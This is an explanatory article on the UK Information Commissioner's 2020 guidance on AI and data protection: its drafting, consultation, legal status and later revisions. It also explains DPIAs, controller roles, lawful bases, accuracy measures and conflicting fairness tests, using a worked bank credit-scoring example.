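# The UK Information Commissioner's July 2020 Guidance on AI and Data Protection

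## Origins, legal status and reception

The *Guidance on AI and data protection* explains how data protection law applies to artificial intelligence systems that process information about people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator for data protection and freedom of information, published it on 30 July 2020. The ICO had released a draft for consultation that February, titled *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*. The guidance contains both the ICO's reading of what the law already required and its advice on good practice.

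The guidance is based on two laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. The GDPR is an EU law that applied in the UK until January 2021, when a UK version, the UK GDPR, replaced it. Part 2 of the Act adapts the GDPR to the UK, while Parts 3 and 4 set separate rules for law enforcement authorities and the intelligence services. The ICO wrote most of the guidance to apply under all of these regimes.

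Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a bank builds a model to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay, its application forms and repayment records are personal data, and so is the score the model gives a named applicant. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. A cloud company that stores the records and runs the model on the bank's instructions is a processor, which processes personal data on a controller's behalf.

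In training, the bank's data scientists build the model from past examples. They might start with records of thousands of old loans, including each borrower's income, debts and whether they repaid, and adjust the model until its predictions fit those outcomes. In inference, the bank applies the finished model to a new applicant whose outcome nobody knows yet. Data protection law covers both phases because both use personal data, but training decides nothing about the past borrowers, while inference may lead the bank to refuse the new applicant a loan. If the bank instead buys its model from a software firm that trained it on personal data, that firm is a controller for the training, as the ICO pointed out in the draft.

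### From call for input to publication

By early 2020, AI was one of the ICO's top three strategic priorities. The ICO had published a report on big data, AI and machine learning in 2014 and updated it in 2017. It was also working with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on separate guidance about explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. It still wanted a method for checking whether a particular AI system complied with the law, and in March 2019 it opened a call for input on what it called an AI auditing framework.

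Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who had joined the ICO as a research fellow in AI, did much of the work on the guidance. Through 2019 he and his colleagues published a series of blog posts, each on one problem (such as human review of automated decisions, or attacks that extract personal data from a model), and invited comments. Many of these topics became sections of the draft guidance, which the ICO published on 19 February 2020. The ICO moved the consultation deadline from 1 April to 1 May because of the pandemic. It published the final text three months after the consultation closed. Simon McDougall, the deputy commissioner responsible for technology, described the guidance in his announcement, *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, as the result of two years of research and consultation by Binns and the ICO's AI team.

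The ICO divided the draft into four parts and kept that division in July:

- Part one is about accountability and governance, including the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented assessment of the risks that processing poses to people.
- Part two takes in lawfulness, fairness and transparency, along with the performance of AI systems and possible discrimination.
- Part three deals with security and data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose needs.
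- Part four concerns individual rights, including rights over automated decisions.

The ICO wrote the guidance for two groups who do not usually read the same documents: people in compliance roles, such as data protection officers, lawyers and risk managers, and technologists, from machine learning developers to cybersecurity managers. In the final version, the ICO added a short passage at the start of each part saying who it was for, after respondents asked for clearer warning of sections that a lawyer would need an engineer to interpret.

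The ICO was relaxed about the definition of AI and gave two in its draft. One, from the research community, describes methods by which a non-human system can "learn from experience and imitate human intelligent behaviour". The other, from earlier data protection work, covers computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. The ICO concentrated on machine learning, which it described as using computation to create statistical models, typically from large quantities of data. It also noted that insurers had been making predictions about people with pen and paper since the 19th century.

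Some respondents thought the ICO's definition of AI was too broad, because it took in systems that nobody would ordinarily call AI. In its summary of the consultation, the ICO conceded that the definition could be read broadly, but it kept two definitions. It replied that neither the GDPR nor the Data Protection Act defines AI, so no legal obligation depends on the definition. This seems right on the legal point, since a bank that scores applicants with a simple regression has the same duties under the GDPR whether or not it calls the regression AI.

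The guidance was one of two outputs of the auditing framework. The other was a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's investigation and assurance teams, who check whether organisations comply. By July the ICO was also planning a toolkit to help organisations audit their own systems.

### Legal force

The guidance was not a statutory code, which is a document that legislation requires the regulator to write and courts to take into account. The Data Protection Act required such codes on data sharing and on online services used by children, but no legislation required one on AI. In the draft, the ICO described the guidance as advice on interpreting the law and recommendations on good practice. It said there was "no penalty if you fail to adopt good practice recommendations", as long as the organisation found another way to comply.

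Some respondents could not tell whether the draft guidance was an interpretation of the law, a statement of best practice, or both. This confusion had practical consequences, for instance in the dispute over when the law requires a DPIA. The ICO answered that the guidance was both and accepted that it could have made this clearer. In the final version, it used "must" for legal obligations under data protection law and "should" for best practice.

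The guidance included both legal requirements and suggestions. A bank, for example, must tell people if it is going to use their personal data to train a model. If it does not, it breaches the GDPR, and the ICO could act on that even if the guidance had never existed. The advice to check the security of the whole chain of software around a model, and not just the model, was only a suggestion. A bank that protected its data adequately in some other way would face no penalty for ignoring it.

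Respondents also found it odd that the ICO presented the text as best practice while using it as a standard for judging compliance, a worry that the two words do not fully remove. The draft openly listed the ICO's own auditors among its intended readers and said that the ICO would use the guidance in its audits. An auditor could therefore ask about a recommendation even though it carried no penalty, and a bank that had not followed it would want a written record of its reasons. This gives a "should" from the regulator more weight than the same advice from a consultant, though it falls short of a legal duty.

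Some respondents also asked whether the ICO had any power to "audit algorithms". The ICO replied that the Data Protection Act gives it various powers of audit and investigation, and that it believed these extend, in some cases, to recovering and analysing "the AI systems themselves". This was a cautious statement of the regulator's view of its own powers, and it neither cited a section of the Act nor specified the cases. The Act lets the ICO serve an assessment notice, which can oblige an organisation to let officials inspect documents and equipment and watch processing as it happens. This power would seem to extend fairly easily to a model that scores loan applicants.

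### What respondents thought of the draft

In its consultation survey, the ICO asked respondents how well pitched each section was and what they thought of the suggested controls, meaning the measures an organisation could take to reduce each risk. It also invited practical examples and general comments. The ICO received 65 responses, 48 through the survey and 17 as separate documents.

The ICO called the response generally positive, and most answers to the broad questions were favourable. On whether the draft was clear about what to consider, 33 respondents said yes and 15 said no. Respondents were most positive about the risk statements and example controls, which 40 found useful and 9 did not. Information was easy to find according to 27 respondents, while 18 disagreed. Opinion on the separate parts of the draft was more divided.

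| Part of the draft | Just right | Too vague | Too detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About this guidance | 32 | 11 | 5 |
| Accountability and governance | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | 21 | 20 | 7 |
| Security and data minimisation | 27 | 14 | 5 |
| Individual rights | 25 | 15 | 5 |

In every row "too vague" beats "too detailed" by at least two to one, and in the two parts with the most law in them it nearly draws level with "just right". (Several of the tallies, once non-responses are counted, come to 49 or 50 and not 48. The ICO did not explain why.)

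These numbers are a weak measure of opinion. People chose whether to respond, and those who read a long draft and filled in a survey about it in the first weeks of a pandemic are not typical of the organisations that use AI. The ICO could not assign a sector to 30 of the 65 respondents. Of the rest, 20 came from the private sector, 6 were individuals, 6 fell under "other", 2 came from the public sector and 1 came from the third sector (charities and similar bodies). The private share could be anywhere from 31% to 77%. Public bodies, which make some of the most consequential decisions about people, may hardly have taken part. The ICO also did not split the ratings between compliance staff and technologists, so it is unclear whether the 20 people who found the accountability part too vague were lawyers who wanted firmer rules or engineers who wanted worked procedures.

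A self-selected sample is much more useful for finding faults. If several careful readers cannot tell whether a document states the law, the document has a problem, no matter how many others had no trouble. The written comments helped in this way, and the ICO changed the text in response to many of them.

Emre Kazim, Danielle Mendes Thame Denny and Adriano Koshiyama reached a similar view in *AI auditing and impact assessment* (2021), an academic review of the guidance. They thought it had too few case studies and templates. They also objected to its focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as the bank's old loans. The guidance gave less help to developers of systems that find patterns in data without such answers, or that learn by trial and error from a reward.

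Their paper appeared after July 2020 but reviews the February draft, so some of its complaints were already out of date. The final version had the glossary of technical terms they wanted and some examples of unfair AI systems, which partly met their request for case studies. Organisations had to wait for the toolkit to get templates. The criticism about supervised learning seems to stand, since the ICO mentioned no widening to other kinds of learning when it listed its changes.

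### Where the guidance stands now

The version now online is a revision of the 2020 text that the ICO issued on 15 March 2023. According to the change log in the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, UK industry had asked for clearer requirements on fairness. The ICO rearranged the document around the principles of data protection law, splitting up the old part two. Part two's material on statistical accuracy (how often a system's outputs are correct) moved into its own chapter, and its material on lawfulness moved into another, with new sections on what AI systems infer about people. The fairness chapter combines old material with a large amount of new material, including the technical methods for reducing bias and the discussion of how fairness differs from algorithmic fairness.

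In 2023 the ICO added a chapter on transparency and an annex on fairness across the life of an AI system, and expanded the accountability chapter and the glossary. The log lists no changes to the sections on security and data minimisation or on individual rights, so their current wording is probably close to that of 2020. The log can help establish whether a passage in the fairness chapter reflects the ICO's position in 2020.

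The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 and, among other things, changed the rules on automated decisions. The ICO then put a notice on the 2023 edition of the guidance saying it was under review and might change.

The regulator must also prepare a statutory code on the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and the code must address children's data. Ministers made the regulations requiring it, SI 2026/425, on 16 April 2026. The regulations came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

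Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains to clients that the regulations place no new duties on businesses. The finished code, however, will have a legal standing that the 2020 guidance never had. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings, and the regulator will have to have regard to it when enforcing the law. A bank would not break the law merely by departing from the code, but it could expect a judge to ask why it had done so.

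No draft of the code appears to have been published by early December 2026. In March, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) said that preparatory work was under way and that separate draft guidance on automated decisions would inform parts of the code. The consultation on that draft guidance ran from 31 March to 29 May. On 8 October the regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that can book, buy or share data on someone's behalf, with a deadline of 20 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the responses will also inform the code. The regulator listed the AI and data protection guidance among the existing work the call builds on, so the guidance remains in use while the review continues. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

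The ICO wrote the guidance, but its successor, the Information Commission, will issue the code. The Commission took over on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's powers used to belong to one person, the Information Commissioner, and now belong to a board whose members share responsibility for decisions. Its role and powers are otherwise the same. The call for evidence, published eight days after the change, still had "ICO" in its title.

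## Accountability, impact assessments and lawful basis

The GDPR's accountability principle makes an organisation responsible for complying with data protection law and for being able to show that it complies. A bank that scores loan applicants fairly but keeps no record of how it chose, tested and approved its model would still fall short of this principle.

The ICO made senior management accountable for data protection in AI. "You cannot delegate these issues to data scientists or engineering teams", it wrote in the draft. Quentin Tannock, a barrister, found the same position in the final text, which he reviewed for the Society for Computers and Law in *AI and Data Protection* (2020). Managers would have to learn enough about AI to question it, have diverse and well-resourced teams, and align training, policies and staff incentives with their risk management plans. The academics who reviewed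 the draft thought start-ups and small firms might find this difficult.

The ICO's draft counted data protection officers among the accountable managers. This was awkward because the GDPR makes these officers independent advisers and makes the organisation responsible for compliance. The 2023 edition of the chapter, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, adds a note that the controller has overall accountability.

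Managers also had to set a risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk they were prepared to accept. The ICO called "zero tolerance" of risks to people's rights unrealistic and said the law did not demand it. Long and Blythe (2020) found this point helpful in *How To Comply With New UK Guidance On AI Privacy*. The term is slightly odd here because a bank, for example, usually sets a risk appetite for its own money, but applicants bear much of the harm if its credit model goes wrong. The bank therefore has to judge the risk from the applicants' side and write down why it thought the risk acceptable. It must still comply with the law, however much risk it is prepared to accept.

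### A DPIA for the credit-risk model

Much of this record goes into the DPIA. The ICO's main steps for a DPIA are nearly identical in the draft and the 2023 edition, so the July 2020 text very probably had them too. Suppose the bank wants a model to replace its staff in the first sift of loan applications.

The bank starts by describing the processing. The ICO wanted to see where the data comes from, how much there is, how sensitive it is, how many people it covers and whether they would expect this use of it. The bank should identify where the model's output affects an applicant and where staff can overturn it. It should also explain any margin of error that could make the results unfair. If the model is much less reliable for people with short credit histories, the bank should say so in the description.

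The bank then consults the people affected. In the draft, the ICO told organisations to seek the views of these people, or their representatives, unless there was a good reason not to. The data protection lawyers Long and Blythe thought this "virtually impossible" for a company with no direct contact with those affected. They welcomed the final version, in which the ICO accepted that a company need not consult if it can show that doing so would compromise commercial confidentiality, undermine security, or be disproportionate or impracticable. Article 35(9) of the GDPR already protected commercial interests and security, so the concession was smaller than it looks. A bank that writes to its borrowers every month would struggle to show that surveying them is impracticable.

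The next step is to test whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Going through two years of card payments may not be necessary if the bank could predict defaults about as well from income and existing debts. In the final text, the ICO asked organisations for evidence that they had considered less risky alternatives and for their reasons for rejecting them, according to Mills & Reeve's *Protecting personal data in AI* (2020), a law firm's summary. To judge proportionality, the bank weighs its interest in using the model against the harm that bias or mistakes could do to applicants. The ICO also suggested comparing human and algorithmic accuracy, which seems a good idea because loan officers make mistakes too, and the bank may not have counted them.

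The bank then gives each risk a score or level for likelihood and severity. It might decide that wrongly refusing a reliable borrower is likely and fairly serious, while an attacker extracting borrowers' details from the model is unlikely but very serious. The ICO wanted organisations to consider more than privacy, because a model can also repeat past discrimination, and a system that blocks online posts can restrict free expression.

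For each risk, the bank looks for safeguards, such as collecting less data, letting people opt out or training the staff who use the scores. It asks its data protection officer for advice and records whether each measure reduces or eliminates the risk. Some risk can remain, but if the bank cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before the processing starts.

A DPIA with enough technical detail for a data scientist will be hard for most non-specialists to understand, so the ICO suggested that organisations might keep two versions, although the law did not require this. One would be a full technical description for specialists, and the other would explain more simply how the personal data going in relates to the results coming out. Mayer Brown's *UK Information Commissioner's Office publishes guidance on artificial intelligence and data protection* (2020) describes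 the simpler version as one to share with the people whose data the system processes. Long and Blythe suggested that firms selling AI could also give it to customers who are checking the product before they buy.

The academics who reviewed the draft objected to the timing of the DPIA. The ICO wanted organisations to begin it at the earliest stages of a project and to include margins of error, but a bank cannot know a model's margins of error until it has built and tested a few models. It may not know all the effects on applicants at the start either.

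The ICO's advice to treat the DPIA as a "live" document resolves most of this. Training on old loan records is itself processing, so the bank needs a DPIA before it trains the model. It can start by setting out how it will measure errors and how many it would tolerate. After testing, it can add the actual error figures, and it can still drop the model before any applicant is affected. It would review the DPIA again if its customers changed or people began adjusting their behaviour to get better scores.

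One part of the objection still holds. In the draft, the ICO said that the "proven ability" of a system should drive its deployment, but a bank cannot prove a model's ability in a DPIA written before the model is trained. In the 2023 edition, the ICO asks instead for evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution, which a bank can supply at the start.

### When the law requires a DPIA

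The GDPR requires a DPIA before processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The law firm CMS took a post in the ICO's earlier blog series, *Data Protection Impact Assessments and AI*, to mean that using AI on personal data would "usually" trigger this requirement. The ICO's draft guidance was stricter, telling organisations that they were "legally required to complete a DPIA" if they used AI systems that process personal data, with no exception.

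The ICO's reason was that AI appeared on its list of processing likely to result in high risk. But in the same passage it referred readers to that list for the criteria that are high risk "in combination with others", which suggests that the use of AI was not always enough on its own. Respondents to the consultation said the ICO had misread the law.

A tool that suggests meeting rooms to a dozen employees based on their past bookings processes personal data but seems unlikely to pose a high risk. The ICO accepted in July 2020 that not every use of AI is high risk. It still thought organisations would need a DPIA for the "vast majority" of AI systems that process personal data, but it gave no count to support this.

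Tannock's review lists three cases in which the GDPR always requires a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of special category data, which gets extra legal protection because it is sensitive;
- systematic monitoring of public places on a large scale.

SCL and the ICO both cite Article 35(3)(a) for all three, but the second and third are in points (b) and (c). The bank's model falls under the first, so the dispute did not affect it.

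The change mattered more to firms with modest uses of AI. However, Data Protection Report's *Algorithmic decision-making and the UK ICO's guidance on AI* (2020) warned that a firm that decides against a DPIA must still document how it reached that conclusion. For a borderline system, doing the DPIA might be easier.

### Who is the controller?

Suppose that, instead of building its own model, the bank sends applicants' details to a scoring firm, which runs them through a model it trained earlier and returns a score. The firm is still a controller for the training, but when it scores an applicant for the bank, it is more likely to be a processor, with the bank as controller. The firm's legal duties can therefore differ between training the model and scoring applicants with it.

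A contract between organisations does not settle which of them is a controller, because that legally depends on who decides the purposes and essential means of the processing in practice. In the draft guidance, the ICO tried to sort typical decisions about AI into two groups.

| Decisions that suggest a controller | Decisions a processor may be able to make |
|---|---|
| Where the training data comes from | Which programming language and code libraries to use |
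| What the model should predict | How to store the data and the models |
| Which kinds of algorithm and which facts about people to use | How to reduce the computing power needed |
| How to balance false positives against false negatives | Which virtual machines or interfaces to run the model on |
| How to test and update the model | Which security measures to use |

By this test, the scoring firm could become a joint controller even if it only made predictions for the bank. The ICO gave the example of a provider whose clients cannot choose the balance between false positives and false negatives, or add or remove facts the model uses. Such a provider strongly influences how the processing works. If the firm kept the bank's data to improve its own model, it would be a controller for that use and would need its own lawful basis, and the bank would have to agree to share the data for that purpose.

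Some respondents thought the ICO had classed processors' work as controllers' work. In the final version, the ICO brought the section closer to its general guidance on controllers and processors. It postponed the harder questions, especially those about cloud processing, until it revised its cloud computing guidance in 2021, and it promised to work with the government and consult on them. According to Tannock's review, the final version said that choices about model settings and error balance *could* make a firm a controller, where the draft had said "likely".

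This was probably the least useful part of the final guidance for firms that sell AI. Tannock called the ways a firm could become a controller, perhaps by accident, "legion". Long and Blythe complained that there was still little clarity, particularly about a developer's role once a customer is using its product. The delay also lasted longer than planned. In the March 2023 edition, the ICO still said it intended to explore these issues when it reviewed its cloud guidance "in 2021".

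### From trade-offs to competing interests

An organisation that uses AI often has aims that conflict. In the draft, the ICO discussed four of these conflicts, which it called "trade-offs". More training data tends to make a model more accurate but puts more people's privacy at risk. Reducing discrimination can make a model somewhat less accurate. A complex model may be more accurate than a simple one but harder to explain. An explanation can reveal personal data or trade secrets, although the ICO thought the risk to trade secrets was quite low.

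By July the ICO had replaced the term "trade-offs" with "competing interests". It had decided that "trade-offs" was misleading because it could imply that an organisation may give up one legal obligation to meet another. The draft had already included a warning that nobody can "trade" away compliance, so the law had not changed, but the new term was better. A bank cannot justify keeping irrelevant data about its borrowers by pointing to the accuracy of its model, but it can fairly cite accuracy when arguing about how much data its purpose needs.

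Verdict, a technology news site, quoted the new phrase "competing considerations and interests", but several law firms kept using the old term, "trade-offs", and so did the ICO in parts of the 2023 edition.

Under either name, the bank had to identify these conflicts, look for technical ways to reduce them, decide who had the final say and review the decision regularly. It also had to document its assessment "to an auditable standard", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes guidance on artificial intelligence*. If it bought a model, it had to make its own evaluation before signing. The ICO's example was a CV-screening tool that needs a lot of information about each candidate. A buyer that cannot justify collecting so much should ask the vendor to change the tool or find another vendor.

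Long and Blythe found the expected level of detail unclear and the examples fairly limited. The ICO had partly caused this in July by removing the sections on particular conflicts and moving some of their content elsewhere in the guidance.

It also removed a worked example. In the draft, the ICO had suggested plotting possible designs for the system on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. The best available designs formed a curve that economists call a production-possibility frontier, along which a design can gain accuracy only by losing privacy, or the reverse.

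The ICO drew three versions of the curve. In the first, no design scored well on both measures. In the second, designs in the middle of the curve lost little on either measure, so a manager who preferred an extreme design would have to justify its greater loss on one of them. The third had a minimum acceptable level for each measure, and no design met both. In that case, the ICO advised looking for other methods or data, redefining the problem or not using AI for it.

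Several respondents doubted that this would work in practice, and the academic reviewers thought the numbers on the axes would be hard to calculate. Privacy, unlike accuracy, has no natural unit. The ICO suggested measuring it by things like the amount of data, its sensitivity and how easily it identifies someone.

Suppose, for example, that the bank has three models. The first uses 10 facts about each applicant and is right 80% of the time, the second uses 40 facts and is right 85% of the time, and the third uses 200 facts and is right 86% of the time. If the bank measures privacy by counting facts, the 40-fact model looks like the sensible compromise, because the last percentage point of accuracy requires 160 more facts. But if the 30 facts added to the first model are about medical spending and the next 160 are trivial, most of the loss of privacy comes with the move from 10 facts to 40,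 and the middle model no longer looks like a good compromise. Both measures rank the three models in the same order, but they produce curves of different shapes, and the manager was supposed to use the shape to choose a model.

The ICO agreed that the example was less helpful than it had thought and deleted it "to avoid confusion". It kept a short discussion of mathematical methods. One is constrained optimisation, which could find the most accurate model that stays under a set limit on some measure of discrimination. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a dataset or model. The ICO warned that these methods are hard to apply and that values like fairness are hard to measure. An organisation that used them would still have to justify its choice in words.

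### Lawful bases for training and deployment

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and the ICO advised organisations to consider training and deployment separately because they have different purposes and risks. A facial recognition system trained to recognise faces in general might then be used to prevent crime, unlock accounts or tag friends in photos, and each use might need its own basis. An organisation should choose and document its basis before it starts, include it in its privacy notice, and not change it later without good reason.

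**Consent** has to be specific, informed and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It suits organisations that deal directly with the people concerned, but valid consent is harder to obtain as the number of planned uses grows. If a bank will not consider an application without scoring it, the applicant has little real choice, so consent looks like a weak lawful basis.

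**Contract** covers processing that is objectively necessary to provide a service to someone or to take steps they asked for beforehand, such as giving them a quote. The bank may be able to use it for scoring an applicant, but it is unlikely to work for training or for general "service improvement". The academic reviewers found this inconsistent, since nobody can build an accurate machine learning model without training it. But the question is whether the bank needs *this* applicant's data to serve this applicant. The ICO explains in *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?*, a later edition of the text, that one person's record should have a negligible effect on a model built from a very large dataset.

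The July guidance explained **legal obligation** as a lawful basis more clearly than the draft had, after respondents asked for this. In the draft, the ICO gave the example of detecting money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. In its consultation response, the ICO said that an organisation could also rely on this basis to audit and test its AI systems if a law required it to. The organisation would have to identify the obligation and could not use the data for anything else. Mayer Brown's summary gives the Equality Act 2010 as a possible source of such an obligation.

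**Public task** applies to official functions and to tasks in the public interest that are set out in law. It is mostly for public authorities, so the bank could rarely use it.

**Vital interests** could cover an AI system that reads the brain scan of an unconscious patient in an emergency. The ICO thought this basis very unlikely to cover training, even for a system that might later save lives, because training rarely protects the people whose data the developer uses.

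**Legitimate interests** is the most flexible basis, and Tannock noted that AI developers often rely on it. The organisation must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and balance it against the interests and rights of the people affected. Processing data is not necessary merely because it might improve a prediction. Respondents asked about early research, when a developer may not know exactly what it is building. The ICO replied that legitimate interests might still be appropriate, but that in some cases the developer should review its assessment, or find another basis, as its purposes became more specific.

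For the bank, this probably means relying on legitimate interests for training and on contract for scoring. It might prefer legitimate interests for both, but under the law in 2020 it could not rely on them for scoring if the model refused loans without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR allowed such decisions only where they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

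### Sensitive data that a model infers

Special category data, such as data about health or religion, needs a lawful basis and also a separate condition under Article 9 of the GDPR. Some of these conditions bring further requirements under the Data Protection Act. Data about criminal offences has its own rules under Article 10. Even an organisation with a good reason to use sensitive data, such as testing a model for bias, must identify which condition applies before it begins.

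This is difficult when the organisation does not know it has such data. The bank may never ask about health or religion, but a model that processes card payments could detect regular spending at a pharmacy or donations to a mosque. Respondents asked when they would need an Article 9 condition in such cases. The ICO said an organisation that was unsure might want to identify a condition anyway to reduce its risk, although the law did not require this. It would also matter whether the organisation meant to infer sensitive data and whether it could be reasonably certain that it had not.

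This advice is hard to follow because Article 9 has no equivalent of legitimate interests, so a commercial lender might have to ask for explicit consent to an inference it does not know it is making. Removing the card payments from the model could be simpler.

The ICO reworded its 2023 section on inferences in October 2024. It no longer treats the certainty of an inference as a relevant factor, but says its underlying policy has not changed. The ICO now asks whether an organisation is intentionally drawing a sensitive inference or intentionally treating someone differently because of one. By that test, a bank whose model unintentionally infers customers' religion would seem to fall outside Article 9. But the ICO also says in the same section that an inference is likely to be special category data if the organisation "can" infer the information, so Article 9 could still apply to the bank.

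## Accuracy, discrimination and human review of automated decisions

Suppose a bank's file on a loan applicant gives her income as £25,000 when she earns £40,000, and the bank's model puts her risk of default at 60%. The income figure is wrong, and the GDPR's accuracy principle requires the bank to take all reasonable steps to correct it. The score is harder to call wrong, even if she borrows the money and repays all of it, because the bank said only that she would probably default.

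The ICO used "accuracy" for the legal principle and "statistical accuracy" for how often an AI system gets the right answer on test cases. The legal principle covers a model's outputs as well as its inputs, but the ICO did not take it to mean that a model must be right 100% of the time. It wanted organisations to record outputs as predictions, not facts. In the 2023 edition, the ICO calls them "statistically informed guesses". That edition's change log lists this chapter as old content, so the July 2020 text was probably much the same. A bank that scores an applicant should also record which system produced the score, and add a note if it later finds that the score relied on the wrong income. The applicant can ask the bank to add evidence against the score to her file.

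The ICO tied statistical accuracy to fairness, which in data protection law means using people's data in ways they would reasonably expect and without unjustified adverse effects. One wrong prediction does not breach this principle, but a bank that refuses loans using a model barely better than guesswork harms applicants for no good reason, so the ICO wanted systems to be "sufficiently" accurate for their purpose. This standard is sensible, since an error rate tolerable for choosing adverts may be far too high for refusing loans, but it sets no minimum accuracy for the bank's model.

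### Which errors matter

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. In the draft, the ICO gave the example of an inbox where 90% of emails are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, but it blocks every genuine email.

The same thing can happen with loans. In an invented example, 1,000 people in group B apply to the bank, and 200 of them would default. The model flags 250 people as likely defaulters, of whom 125 would default. The other 125 are false positives, reliable payers flagged by mistake. The model also misses 75 defaulters, who are false negatives. It is right about the 125 defaulters it catches and the 675 reliable payers it does not flag, so its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a model that flagged nobody.

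The ICO suggested two more useful measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who would default, here 125 out of 250, or 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, here 125 out of 200, or 62.5%.

A model that flags nobody has a recall of zero. The bank can usually raise recall by flagging more people, but it will then tend to flag more people who pay reliably, which lowers precision.

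The ICO told organisations to decide which errors to avoid based on how severe the risks were. In lending, a false positive denies a reliable payer a loan, while a false negative costs the bank money and may leave someone with a debt they cannot pay. The academics who reviewed the draft noted that its measures only suited classification, such as sorting people into likely defaulters and everyone else. The measures are little help with a model that predicts an amount, such as someone's future income.

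The ICO also warned that there may be no reliable truth to test a model against. If a model labels social media posts as offensive, for example, its "accuracy" may only measure how closely it matches the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data. A bank has a related problem because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The 125 false positives are easy to count in an invented example, but a real bank would have to lend to some flagged applicants to find them.

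A model can also become less accurate as the population or people's behaviour changes, which is known as concept drift or model drift. A recession, for example, might change who defaults on loans. The ICO wanted organisations to monitor errors after launch, more often where mistakes do more harm, and to decide in advance what would trigger retraining. If the skills a job needs change every two years, an employer should consider retraining its CV-scoring model at least that often. An organisation that buys an AI system should agree with the vendor on regular reviews of the system's accuracy.

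### Where discrimination comes from

When the final guidance came out, McDougall named discrimination and bias among the challenges of AI. In the draft, the ICO used the example of a bank that tests its credit model and finds it tends to give women lower scores. The ICO offered two main explanations for this.

One cause of discrimination is unbalanced training data. If few women borrowed in the past, a model that predicts loan repayment will mostly fit the patterns among men. It may then underestimate women's likelihood of repaying, even if the women in the data repaid more often than the men.

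The second problem is that the data may reflect past discrimination. The ICO said that if prejudiced staff used to reject women's applications more often, a model trained on that data is likely to do the same. This is clearly true of a model that learns from past decisions, such as a CV filter trained on who got hired. It fits the ICO's own example less well, because that model learns from whether previous borrowers repaid, and the women the bank rejected never became borrowers. The prejudice would mostly result in women missing from the data, which is the first problem again.

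For unbalanced data, the ICO suggested adding or removing records, such as adding more loan applications from women. For data that reflects discrimination, an organisation could change the data, the learning process or the finished model. Respondents to the consultation suggested other causes of discrimination, and the ICO included some of them in the July 2020 guidance. The 2023 edition mentions biased labels, developers' cultural assumptions and badly chosen objectives, such as a definition of the "best candidate" that contains assumptions about gender.

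### Three tests that conflict

The bank needs a way to measure fairness to know whether any of these remedies has worked. The ICO's draft described three kinds of test. The 2023 edition describes them more briefly and without the draft's names, so it is unclear how much of this detail the July 2020 text included.

**Anti-classification** requires the model to leave out protected characteristics, such as sex or race, but other facts can act as proxies for them. Occupation often correlates with sex, and attendance at a single-sex school reveals it. Removing every proxy might leave the bank with very little to predict from.

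**Outcome or error parity** compares results between groups. Outcome parity means the model gives each group good and bad outcomes at the same rate. Error parity means it makes mistakes about each group at the same rate. The bank can check false positives and false negatives separately.

**Equal calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, men and women the model puts in a "low risk" category should go on to repay at the same rate.

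These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose 1,000 people in group A also apply to the bank, and 300 of them would default. The model flags 500 people in the group, of whom 250 would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged and would default | 250 | 125 |
| Risk of default if flagged | 50% | 50% |
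| Risk of default if not flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Reliable payers wrongly flagged | 250 of 700 (35.7%) | 125 of 800 (15.6%) |

The model passes the calibration test because, in both groups, flagged people have a 50% risk and unflagged people have a 10% risk. It fails outcome parity because it flags twice as many people in group A as in the other group. It also fails error parity, because a reliable payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

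This follows from the groups' different default rates. If 50% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people default in both groups, a group with a share *f* flagged has a default rate of 0.5*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*), or 0.1 + 0.4*f*. The model must therefore flag 50% of group A, whose default rate is 30%, and 25% of group B, whose default rate is 20%.

The bank could force equal outcomes by clearing 250 of group A's 500 flagged applicants at random. But about 125 of them would default, so the 750 people in group A without a flag would now include 175 defaulters, or 23.3%, compared with 10% in group B. Calibration would be gone. The ICO said that equal calibration is incompatible with the parity tests except in rare cases where outcomes are equally distributed between the groups. (A model that never made a mistake could also pass the calibration and error tests, but no lender has one.)

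There are good arguments for both equal calibration and error parity. Equal calibration lets the bank treat people with the same predicted risk the same way. Error parity protects the reliable payer in group A, who is otherwise more likely to be refused because of how others in the group behave. Calibration also takes the default rates as given, even if group A defaults more often because lenders used to charge it more.

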